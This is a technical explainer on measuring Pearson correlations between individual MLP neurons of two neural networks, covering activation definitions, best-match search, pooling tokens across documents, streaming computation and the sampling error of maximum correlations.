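# Correlating individual neurons between two neural networks: how sample size, sequence length and activation distributions affect the result

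## What is compared: MLP neurons, two networks and the Pearson correlation

Neuron correlation compares two neural networks one unit at a time. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records how strongly one neuron in each network activates at every point of those inputs, and computes the Pearson correlation r between the two lists of activations. The two neurons rise and fall together when r is near 1 and have little or no linear relation when it is near 0. Li, Yosinski and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers in *Convergent Learning* (2015), and others have since applied it to language models, the main subject here.

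### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word such as "on" often has four tokens, with or without an initial capital and with or without a preceding space. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 1,024 numbers in the medium-sized GPT-2) and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes the vector at each position separately.

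The MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalised vector at one token position, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are vectors of constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In GPT-2 medium, W_in turns the 1,024 numbers into 4,096, σ transforms each of the 4,096, and W_out turns the result back into 1,024 numbers, which the model adds to the vector it is carrying forward. Each of the 4,096 intermediate coordinates is an MLP neuron. With 24 layers the model has 98,304 of them, and every neuron has one value for every token of the input.

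The correlation between two neurons could be computed on their pre-activations or their activations. A neuron's pre-activation is z = w_in · x + b_in, where w_in is its row of W_in and b_in is its bias. Its activation is σ(z), which W_out multiplies, so this is the value that affects the rest of the network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri et al., 2026) both define r on the activation. The two choices generally give different values of r because σ flattens part of the range.

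ReLU, the oldest common choice of σ, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It turns pre-activations of −3, −1, 3, −2 and 2 into 0, 0, 3, 0 and 2. GPT-2 uses GELU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. It turns −1 into about −0.16 and 2 into about 1.95.

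Gated units have largely superseded both in large language models, as *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these blocks cheaper to run, notes. A gated neuron has two incoming weight vectors, w_gate and w_in. In the most common variant, SwiGLU, its activation is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is another smooth relative of ReLU. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a version with GELU in place of Swish. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate factor is 2, a linear factor of 3 gives an activation of 6 and a linear factor of −3 gives −6.

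In these models, "activation" can mean two things. Gerstner and Schütze use it for the product, while Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, use it for the gate factor alone, which is 2 both times in the example above. Two neurons' gate values could therefore correlate strongly while their products barely correlate. The product is the closer counterpart of σ(z) in the older formula, because it is what the output weights multiply. A study of gated models needs to state which quantity it correlated.

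### Computing r

Take two lists of n activations, u for a neuron in one network and v for a neuron in the other, over the same n tokens. With ū and v̄ for their means,

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ(uᵢ − ū)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² )

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two neurons' activation lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the input is "She left Oslo for Rome", each word is one token, and both neurons activate mainly on city names. The activations in this example are invented.

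| Token | u | v | u − ū | v − v̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| left | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| for | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Rome | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The means are 1 and 2. The products sum to 11, the squared deviations of u sum to 8 and those of v to 18, so r = 11/√(8 × 18) = 11/12, or about 0.92. Both neurons activate on the cities, and r is below 1 mainly because v also has a small activation on "left".

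Replacing every value of v with 10v + 4 gives 4, 24, 54, 4 and 34. The mean becomes 24 and each deviation from it is ten times larger, so the numerator becomes 110, the denominator becomes 120, and the correlation is still 11/12. In general, adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change r, because r uses only deviations from the mean. Multiplying the activations by a positive number doesn't change r either, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Multiplying by a negative number flips the sign of r. Other similarity measures lack one or both of these properties. Cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the means, is unchanged by positive rescaling but falls from 0.94 to 0.81 when 4 is added to every value of v.

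These invariances suit neural networks because the scale of a hidden neuron is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, since ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list this among the parameter changes that preserve a network's function. GELU does not satisfy the identity exactly, but activation sizes still differ in practice. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, centre and standardise activations before comparing them because their magnitudes can vary greatly in some pretrained text models. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it is independent of scale.

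Because the Pearson correlation is insensitive to scale, it can miss a change in how strongly a neuron affects later layers. If further training doubled a neuron's activation on every token, r between the old and new activations would be exactly 1, even though the neuron's contribution to the MLP's output would also double unless its output weights had shrunk to match.

Gerstner and Schütze observe that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the sign changes in the activation and the output weights cancel. Two gated neurons that do exactly the same job can therefore have r = −1, and a search for the highest r would miss the pair unless it also looked at large negative values.

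### Same-index comparison and best-match correlation

Researchers use r to answer two different questions. The first is whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on new and usually narrower data, changed a particular neuron. The fine-tuned copy starts from the original model's weights, so neuron k of a layer in the copy began as neuron k of that layer in the original. It is therefore natural to correlate the two directly, in a same-index comparison.

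Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, give an example with a recurrent network rather than a transformer. They took a model trained to label words in news text, fine-tuned it on social media posts, and correlated every unit after fine-tuning with every unit before. They looked only at the diagonal of the resulting matrix, which pairs each unit with itself. They also looked at which words activated single units most. One unit that had activated on proper nouns such as "George" came to activate on any capitalised word during fine-tuning, including "Man" and "Father".

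There is encouraging but mostly indirect evidence that a neuron index keeps its meaning when a large language model is fine-tuned. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and found that the token most strongly tied to each neuron stayed the same for 75.4% of neurons. Neuron 1,442 of layer 26 was tied to "dog" in both models, and fixing it at a high value made the tuned model always name dogs as its favourite animal.

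Tanwar and colleagues compared the on/off patterns of whole layers in pretrained and fine-tuned models from three families, and found small differences throughout. They measured edit distance, which allows one pattern to be shifted relative to the other, so it can understate how many neurons differ at the same index. Neither study computed r. A neuron can keep its top token or its on/off pattern while its correlation with its former activations drops.

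The other use of r is to ask whether anything in an independently trained network resembles neuron k. Here the index is useless. Write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing its activation times its column of W_out. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so one can reorder the neurons of a layer freely as long as each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along. In matrix form, let P be a matrix that reorders the coordinates of a vector and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the original order. Replace W_in with P W_in, b_in with P b_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ. Because σ treats each coordinate separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, and so

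W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x + P b_in) + b_out = W_out Pᵀ P σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out = MLP(x)

A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! such orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits, and all of them compute the same function. Training from a different random start is no more likely to arrive at one ordering than another. Shuffling one layer of a network in this way produces a functionally identical network. Comparing neurons with the same index in the original and shuffled layers would pair them more or less at random and give mostly low values of r, while searching the whole layer would find a partner with r = 1 for every neuron.

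Comparing independent networks therefore requires a search for matching neurons. The best-match correlation of neuron k is the largest r between k and any candidate neuron in the other network. Li and colleagues searched only the corresponding layer, which is all the shuffling argument requires. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer because a similar neuron might form at a different depth, though most of the best matches were at similar depths. The wider search takes a lot of computation, since it covers about 9.7 billion pairs between two copies of GPT-2 medium.

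Several neurons can have the same best match. A one-to-one assignment instead uses each neuron once and maximises the total correlation. Li and colleagues found that the two procedures agreed for most units, especially the well-matched ones, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that one network might have six units for faces and another five, so a one-to-one assignment would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Letting neurons share partners therefore seems better for finding out whether a neuron has a counterpart at all. Dravid and colleagues are stricter and keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

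Equivalent networks can differ by more than shuffling and rescaling. Theiss and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer may also contain duplicates of a neuron, or extra neurons whose outputs cancel. Duplicates do not harm a best-match search, because each correlates perfectly with the original. The cancelling neurons may have no counterpart in the other network, so a low best match for one of them would not be evidence about the function the network computes.

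### Why researchers compute it

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the neurons of translation and language models by their best match in separately trained models, hypothesising that several networks would share the most important neurons. The ranking requires no labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues started from the related idea that neurons that recur across networks are more likely to have a clear meaning, and most of the recurring neurons they found did. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same kind of score to follow such neurons during training.

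Researchers also use correlation to merge models. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network, because the average mixes unrelated neurons. Verma and Elbayad used correlations to reorder the neurons of one model to match the other before averaging, which requires a one-to-one assignment. The resulting models consistently had a lower loss than those merged by plain averaging.

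The oldest motive for comparing neurons between networks is to find out whether different networks learn the same representations. Li and colleagues studied this question in image classifiers. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in the other network ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some features had almost exact counterparts and others had none in any single unit. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which also registers nonlinear dependence, and got qualitatively the same result.

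All of these uses rest on one number per pair of neurons, the Pearson correlation r, and drawing conclusions about the networks from it requires answering several questions. How should activations from many passages be combined into a single list, and which tokens should be left out? How many tokens are needed for a stable estimate of r, and how much does picking the highest of thousands or billions of candidates raise it by chance? Do neighbouring tokens in a long passage count as separate observations? What happens to r when a neuron is silent on nearly every token and very active on a few? How large must r be to exceed what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find? When can r be low even though two networks share a representation, or high even though they don't?

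## From samples and positions to one list per neuron

The formula for r takes two lists of numbers, but a layer's activations over many passages form a three-dimensional array of sequences × positions × neurons. If a researcher runs GPT-2 medium on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens each, a single layer yields 1,000 × 512 × 4,096 activations, about 2.1 billion. Each neuron has a grid of 1,000 rows and 512 columns, which the researcher has to turn into a list before computing r.

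### Flattening

The usual method is flattening, which joins all positions of all sequences into one long list per neuron:

1. Run the same S sequences of T tokens through both models.
2. Record the activation of every neuron at every position. This gives each model an array of S × T × N numbers, where N is its number of neurons.
3. Lay the sequences end to end, so that position t of sequence s becomes row (s − 1)T + t of a table with ST rows and N columns.
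4. Delete the rows of unwanted tokens, taking the same rows out of both tables.
5. Take one column from each table as u and v, and compute r.

The 1,000 passages become 512,000 rows. Their order has no effect on r, which depends only on sums over rows, but row i must refer to the same token in both tables. Suppose only the second model's software adds a BOS token, the special token that opens a sequence. In the earlier example, "She left Oslo for Rome", u stays at 0, 0, 3, 0, 2. If the second neuron is silent on the BOS token and the researcher keeps the first five entries, v becomes 0, 0, 2, 5, 0, and the correlation drops from 0.92 to −0.08. The two models should also receive the same preceding text, since attention makes a token's activation depend on what came before it.

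Most of the rows that researchers delete in step 4 hold no ordinary text. Models process passages in batches of equal length, so software fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. Gurnee and colleagues dropped padding, newline tokens and BOS tokens, on which some neurons take extreme values. Dropping newlines also changes the mix of text slightly, because they are more common in code and lists than in running prose.

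### What the published studies pooled

Pooling over positions began with images. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations. In the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, this map is 55 × 55 in the first layer and 13 × 13 in the fifth. They counted each combination of an image and a position as one observation, so a first-layer unit has about 151 million values over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A unit in the later, fully connected layers has one value per image, or 50,000. Comparing correlations between the two kinds of layer would therefore mean comparing values computed over image-position pairs with values computed over images.

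*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper by Dravid with other co-authors, applied the same pooling to pairs of very different networks. One network in each pair was a GAN (generative adversarial network), which turns random noise into images. The researchers recorded the GAN's activations while it produced 1,600 images, fed those images to a second network that recognises or encodes images, and correlated the two sets of activation maps.

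In language, Dalvi and colleagues took one value per word from recurrent networks. The later transformer studies used tokens instead of words, and much larger samples. The rows up to 2024 in this table cover the history of the method, and the later rows show more recent practice.

| Study | Year | Inputs | One list entry per | Left out | Neurons searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2015 | ImageNet validation images | Image and position (convolutional layers) or image (fully connected layers) | Nothing stated | Same layer |
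| Dalvi and colleagues | 2018 | An evaluation set of text | Word | Nothing stated | All hidden units of the other models |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | 2023 | 1,600 generated images | Image and position | Nothing stated | All layers |
| Gurnee and colleagues | 2024 | 100 million tokens in sequences of 512 | Token | Padding, BOS and newline tokens | All MLP neurons of four other models |
| Verma and Elbayad | 2024 | About 100,000 sentences from books | Token | Padding | Same layer, one to one |
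| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | 2025 | 5 million tokens, sequence length not stated | Token | Nothing stated | All MLP neurons of four other models |
| Dravid and colleagues, text | 2026 | About 10 million tokens | Span of text that both tokenizers mark off | Nothing stated | All MLP neurons of both models |
| Dravid and colleagues, images | 2026 | 50,000 generated images | Image and position | Tokens without a location | All MLP neurons of both models |

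Verma and Elbayad used BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, and kept the two special markers that open and close every BERT input. If their sentences average 15 tokens without the markers, the markers make up 2 of every 17 entries in each list. In a sample of 512-token sequences, two markers per sequence would be fewer than one entry in 200. If a neuron reacts strongly to the markers, they would influence its r far more in the sample of short sentences.

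The studies also differ in how they combine results from several comparison models. Dalvi and colleagues scored a unit by its highest correlation with any unit in the other models, so a close match in one model was enough for a high score. Gurnee and colleagues took a neuron's highest correlation in each of the four other models and averaged the four values, which favors neurons that recur in all four.

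### Networks that divide the input differently

Step 3 requires both models to divide the text into the same tokens. This holds for copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts, but generally not for models from different families. Gurnee and colleagues named mismatched tokens as an obstacle to extending their work beyond one family. Dravid and colleagues solved this by aligning the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Every token covers a run of bytes, so they could keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers shared and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between neighbouring shared boundaries.

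Take the text "unbelievable results", which is 20 bytes long, with invented splits and activations:

| | Tokens | Boundaries after byte | Activations | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | "un", "believable", " results" | 2, 12, 20 | 0, 6, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Model B | "unbel", "ievable", " results" | 5, 12, 20 | 4, 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

Both tokenizers have a boundary after byte 12 and after byte 20. The aligned text therefore has two spans, "unbelievable" and " results", and adds two values to each neuron's list.

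If the two tokenizers agree everywhere, every token is its own span and the method reduces to ordinary flattening. The more they disagree, the fewer spans there are and the more tokens each average covers. In the example, model A's neuron was inactive on "un" and strongly active on "believable", while model B's neuron was more active on the first piece of the word. Averaging gives both neurons the same value for the word. It can also weaken a real match, for instance if low activations on neighbouring tokens dilute one neuron's sharp response to a single token but not the other's. A correlation between two model families is therefore not exactly comparable to one between two copies of GPT-2. An alternative would be to keep only the last token of each span, where both models have read exactly the same text, but this discards the other tokens.

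Image models have a similar problem when they divide an image into different numbers of patches. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. On an image 224 pixels wide, patches of 16 pixels give a 14 × 14 grid and patches of 14 pixels give a 16 × 16 grid. *Rosetta Neurons* and the 2026 study both enlarge the smaller activation map to match the larger one by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. For example, a point halfway between a cell with activation 0 and a cell with activation 4 gets the value 2. The enlarged map has 256 entries instead of 196 but contains no new information, so counting entries slightly overstates the amount of data. Before interpolating, Dravid and colleagues removed the class and register tokens, which belong to the image as a whole and have no place on the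 grid.

When one of the two networks is a generator, the inputs are also limited to images it makes itself, because its activations exist only for those. To test whether this matters, Dravid and colleagues matched two recognition models on real images and on generated ones. With 25,000 or more images, the generated ones gave about 93% as many matched pairs as the real ones, and the two sets of matches had an overlap of roughly 0.8. The choice of inputs therefore had a modest effect on how many neurons matched and a somewhat larger effect on which ones did.

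### Computing r without storing the activations

Gurnee and colleagues put the cost of storing the activations of two models over 100 million tokens at 36 petabytes. This seems to be a slip. For GPT-2 medium, 98,304 neurons × 100 million tokens × 2 models is about 20 trillion numbers, which take up 39 terabytes at two bytes each and 79 terabytes at four. That is still an awkward amount, and there is no need to store any of it. Expanding the products in the formula for r gives

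r = (Σxᵢyᵢ − n x̄ȳ) / √( (Σxᵢ² − n x̄²) × (Σyᵢ² − n ȳ²) )

where x and y are the two neurons' activations. Every term on the right comes from a running total. A program keeps, for each neuron, the sum of its activations and the sum of their squares, and for each pair of neurons the sum of their products. It runs a batch of text through both models, adds to the totals and throws the activations away.

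The five-token example shows that this gives the same answer. Suppose the first batch is "She left Oslo" and the second is "for Rome".

| Total | First batch | Second batch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σu | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Σv | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Σuv | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Σu² | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Σv² | 29 | 9 | 38 |

With n = 5 and means of 1 and 2, the numerator is 21 − 10 = 11 and the denominator is √((13 − 5) × (38 − 20)) = 12. The result is 11/12, as before.

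The memory this takes grows with the product of the two neuron counts, not with the number of tokens. For two copies of GPT-2 medium, nearly all of it goes to the table of products, whose 9.7 billion entries take up about 39 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest models that Dravid and colleagues compared have around 2 million neurons each, so a table for two of them would have about 4 trillion entries. A program can compute the table in blocks and keep only the best match for each neuron. Dravid and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors to match two models of about 30 billion parameters, and half an hour for models of about 100 million. Gurnee and colleagues suggest restricting the search in larger models to layers at neighbouring depths, where they found most of their best matches.

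The main weakness of running totals is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven significant digits. Once a 32-bit total reaches 16,777,216, adding 1 no longer changes it, so a total that should grow by 1 per token would stop growing about a sixth of the way through 100 million tokens. Adding a whole batch at a time helps because each amount added is larger.

Subtracting one large total from another is also risky. For a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 over 100 million tokens, the sum of squares is about 10,000,010,000 and n x̄² is 10,000,000,000. The difference, which is used to calculate r, is only 10,000. Near 10 billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1,024 apart, so each total can be off by 512 even if every earlier step was exact, and the difference can be wrong by about 10%. Few neurons are likely to vary so little around so large a mean,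 but these errors occur without any warning.

Keeping the totals as 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 digits, removes most of the danger, as does first subtracting a rough estimate of each neuron's mean, which leaves r unchanged. Facebook Research's *neuraltrain.metrics.metrics.OnlinePearsonCorr* uses Welford's method, which updates the means, variance totals and covariance total directly and so never subtracts one huge total from another. For each new pair (x, y), it adds (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) to the covariance total, using the mean of x from before the update and the mean of y from after it.

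### Covariance within and between documents

Flattening discards the information about which document a token came from. Two neurons can then correlate because they respond to the same tokens, or because both are generally more active in certain kinds of document. The law of total covariance separates these two contributions. Let document d contain a share w_d of all tokens, and let ū_d and v̄_d be the neurons' mean activations in it. Then

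Cov(u, v) = Σ w_d Cov_d(u, v) + Σ w_d (ū_d − ū)(v̄_d − v̄)

The first sum is the average covariance within documents, and the second is the covariance of the document means. The identity, with u in both places, splits a neuron's variance in the same way. The identity holds exactly for any set of activations and any way of grouping them.

Consider a made-up corpus in which 20% of the documents are code and the rest are prose, all equally long. Inside every document the two neurons are independent, each with variance 1. In code, however, both have a mean of 2 instead of 0. The overall mean is 0.4, so code documents lie 1.6 above it and prose documents 0.4 below. The covariance of the document means is 0.2 × 1.6² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.64, and their variance is also 0.64. The three obvious ways of computing r from the same activations give very different answers:

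| Method | Covariance | Variance of each neuron | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate within documents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flatten all tokens | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Average each 512-token sequence, then correlate | 0.64 | 0.642 | 0.997 |

Averaging gives such a high correlation because the mean of 512 independent values has only 1/512 of their variance, about 0.002. The unrelated token-by-token variation nearly vanishes, while the difference between code and prose remains. Values at real tokens are not independent, so averaging would reduce the variance less, but even if it fell only to 1/50, r would still be 0.97.

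The flattened value depends on the corpus. Dravid and colleagues classified 11.95% of the validation tokens in the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, as code. With that share in place of 20%, the same two neurons would have r = 0.30. They would have r = 0.50 in an even mixture of code and prose, and r = 0 in prose alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Removing those parts changes the proportions of the rest, so the same pair of neurons could score differently there than in the full Pile. Verma and Elbayad, who got similar results from larger and smaller samples of sentences, suspect that the type and quality of the text matter more than its quantity.

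The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the neurons have a covariance of 0.5 within each document, but code raises one neuron's mean by 2 and lowers the other's by 2. The between-document part is then −0.64, the total covariance is −0.14, and the flattened r is about −0.09. A researcher would conclude that the neurons are unrelated, although their correlation is 0.5 within documents and close to −1 across document averages.

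### Which correlation answers which question

Correlating flattened activations measures whether two neurons are active on the same tokens across a given corpus. It seems the right default for finding a neuron's counterpart in another network, because a true counterpart should be activated by the same documents and the same tokens within them. In the code example, the correlation of 0.39 is a fair summary because a shared preference for code accounts for 39% of each neuron's variance and the rest is unrelated.

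Correlating within documents measures whether the neurons respond to the same tokens once the type of document is fixed. This is useful for neurons that respond to particular words or to grammar, but it would be a poor way to judge a neuron that responds only to the type of text. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active only in medical text, and subtracting each document's mean would remove most of what that neuron represents.

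There are two common ways to compute a within-document correlation. One is to subtract each document's mean from its activations and then flatten, which needs only a small change to the running totals. The other is to compute r separately for each document and average the results, which Facebook Research's routine also offers. Averaging gives a document with hardly any activity as much weight as one where both neurons are very active, and r is undefined in any document where either neuron's activation is constant. For neurons that rarely activate, subtracting the means and flattening is probably safer.

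*Rosetta Neurons* uses a hybrid score to steer an image generator. The score measures how well two neurons' maps agree on one image by summing over that image's positions, but it subtracts means taken over the whole dataset. Two neurons that are uniformly high across the image would therefore get a high score even if their maps shared no spatial pattern. A correlation that used the image's own means could not detect that agreement.

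Averaging each neuron's activations over a sequence before correlating them tests whether two neurons respond to the same documents. This suits cases where the document is the object of interest. Dravid and colleagues, for example, used a neuron to select JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six languages, and scored each function by the neuron's mean activation over its tokens. But a correlation of sequence averages is weak evidence that two neurons do the same thing, since any two neurons with a moderate preference for code could reach a value near 1. Averaging also reduces the number of observations, from 100 million tokens to about 195,000 averages for sequences of 512 tokens.

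A study of individual neurons could compute both the flattened and the within-document correlations in one pass through the data and report them together. For the two neurons in the example, these would be 0.39 and 0, so a reader could see that the whole correlation came from the mixture of code and prose.

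## Sample size: the error of one correlation and of the best of many

A correlation computed on a sample of tokens estimates the correlation over all the text the sample came from, and another sample would give a slightly different value. The two GPT-2 studies used 5 million and 100 million tokens. Whether a study needs that many depends mainly on whether it measures the correlation of one pair of neurons or searches many pairs for the highest correlation.

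### The error of a single correlation

The standard error of r is the standard deviation of the estimates that many samples of the same size would give. For n independent observations of two normally distributed variables, it is approximately

(1 − r²)/√n

The square root comes from averaging. If each neuron's activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, r is the average of n products, one per token. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* (Nicholls, 2014) explains why the error of an average falls with √n. The variance of an average of n terms involves n² products of pairs of terms. If the observations are independent, all of these average to zero except the n products of a term with itself, so the variance falls as 1/n. For two unrelated neurons, the standard error of r is therefore 1/√n. The factor 1 − r² makes the error smaller for strongly related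 neurons, whose activations lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives these margins:

| Independent tokens | True r = 0 | True r = 0.5 | True r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.15 | ±0.037 |
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | ±0.046 | ±0.012 |
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.015 | ±0.0037 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.0020 | ±0.0015 | ±0.00037 |

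Symmetric margins work badly when the sample is small and r is near 1. For the five tokens of "She left Oslo for Rome", r was 11/12 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.07, so the interval would run from 0.78 to 1.06, although no correlation can exceed 1. Fisher's z transform avoids this. It stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For independent, normally distributed data, z is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, use it to test whether two signals correlate at all, and it also gives confidence intervals. For r = 0.5 on 1,000 tokens:

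1. Transform r: z = ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549.
2. Find the margin: 1.96/√997 = 0.062.
3. Add and subtract it, which gives 0.487 and 0.611.
4. Transform back with r = tanh(z), which gives 0.45 and 0.55.

The same steps give an interval from 0.18 to 0.995 for the five-token example, where r was 0.92. We can therefore learn almost nothing from five tokens about how strongly the two neurons are correlated.

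Estimating the correlation of a single pair of neurons takes few tokens by the standards of these studies. A correlation of 0.5 can be estimated to within ±0.01 from about 21,600 independent tokens, roughly the number in 43 sequences of 512 tokens. Unrelated neurons, for which the error is largest, need about 38,400. Real errors are usually larger than these figures imply, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and many neurons are silent on most tokens.

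Same-index comparison involves no search for a partner, so these errors apply to it directly, as long as the researcher doesn't then pick out the neurons that changed most. Suppose the true correlation between a neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning were 0.9 for all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium. On 1,000 tokens, the lowest estimate would be about 0.87, and that neuron would top a list of the most changed neurons even though it changed no more than the others.

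### The best of many unrelated candidates

Picking the extreme value matters much more in a best-match search. Suppose neuron k has no counterpart in the other network, so its true correlation with each of the 98,304 candidates is 0. The estimated correlations scatter around 0 with a standard error of 1/√n, and the search reports the largest.

A rough argument gives the size of the largest chance correlation among m candidates. The share of a normal distribution more than t standard errors above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about m e^(−t²/2) candidates will exceed t. This number drops to one at t = √(2 ln m), which is 4.8 standard errors for m = 98,304.

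The true figure is somewhat lower, because the tail is thinner than e^(−t²/2). Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, give the limiting distribution of the maximum for normal data, and from it the expected maximum is approximately

√(2 ln m) − ln(4π ln m)/(2√(2 ln m)) + 0.577/√(2 ln m)

For 98,304 candidates this is 4.79 − 0.52 + 0.12, or about 4.4 standard errors. A study of gated neurons might also accept large negative correlations, which in effect doubles the number of candidates and raises the figure to 4.5.

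| Unrelated candidates | Expected best, in standard errors | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one layer of GPT-2 medium) | 3.6 | 0.11 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| 98,304 (all its MLP neurons) | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
| 2 million (a model of about 30 billion parameters) | 5.0 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 9.7 billion (all pairs between two copies of GPT-2 medium) | 6.4 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.0064 |

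The number of candidates has a weak effect because it enters through a logarithm. Searching the whole model instead of one layer multiplies the candidates by 24, but about 50% more tokens would compensate for that.

The maximum correlation also varies little from neuron to neuron. For 98,304 candidates, it lies between 4.05 and 4.9 standard errors about 90% of the time. On 1,000 tokens, nearly every neuron without a counterpart would have a best-match correlation between 0.13 and 0.15. A histogram of these values would show a narrow peak well above zero, which could be mistaken for a weak but consistent similarity between the two networks.

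With very few tokens the normal approximation breaks down. For 20 tokens, 4.8/√20 is 1.07, which is impossible. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a bound that stays below 1:

√(1 − m^(−2/(n − 2)))

The bound gives 0.85 for 20 tokens and 0.15 for 1,000. The derivation represents each list of n activations as a point on a sphere by subtracting the list's mean and dividing by its Euclidean length. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their points. The m candidates are points on this sphere, and the bound limits how close a random new point is likely to come to the nearest of them. Adding candidates leaves less empty space on the sphere, while adding tokens raises its dimension and leaves more.

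Zhang's bound requires the neuron being matched to be normally distributed, but the candidates can have any distribution and correlate with one another to any degree. Few neurons are normally distributed, so the bound is only a guide. The best correlation for a rarely active neuron, in particular, can exceed it.

Correlations between neurons within a network reduce the effective number of separate candidates, but this may not lower the largest chance correlation much. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 candidates unrelated to the target, first all independent and then with half of them correlating with one another at 0.8. The distribution of the maximum correlation differed only slightly between the two cases.

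These formulas give an expected spurious best match of about 0.0004 for Gurnee and colleagues, who used 100 million tokens, and 0.002 for *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which used 5 million. The value is 0.0016 for the largest models of Dravid and colleagues, with 10 million tokens and about 2 million candidates. If dependence between tokens cut the effective sample a hundredfold, these figures would rise only tenfold, to 0.02 at most. Sampling noise therefore can't explain best matches of 0.3 or 0.5 in these studies, although it could easily mislead someone running a quick trial on a few thousand tokens.

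### Selection bias and how to remove it

Real neurons usually have many candidates with true correlations above zero, and the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose correlation was overestimated. If 50 candidates each have a true correlation of 0.3 with neuron k, each estimate from 1,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.029. The largest of 50 independent errors averages about 2.2 standard errors, so the reported best match would be around 0.36. If one candidate has a true correlation of 0.7 and no other exceeds 0.3, that candidate has the highest estimate in practically every sample, and there is almost no bias. Reported best matches are therefore most inflated for neurons that have no clear counterpart.

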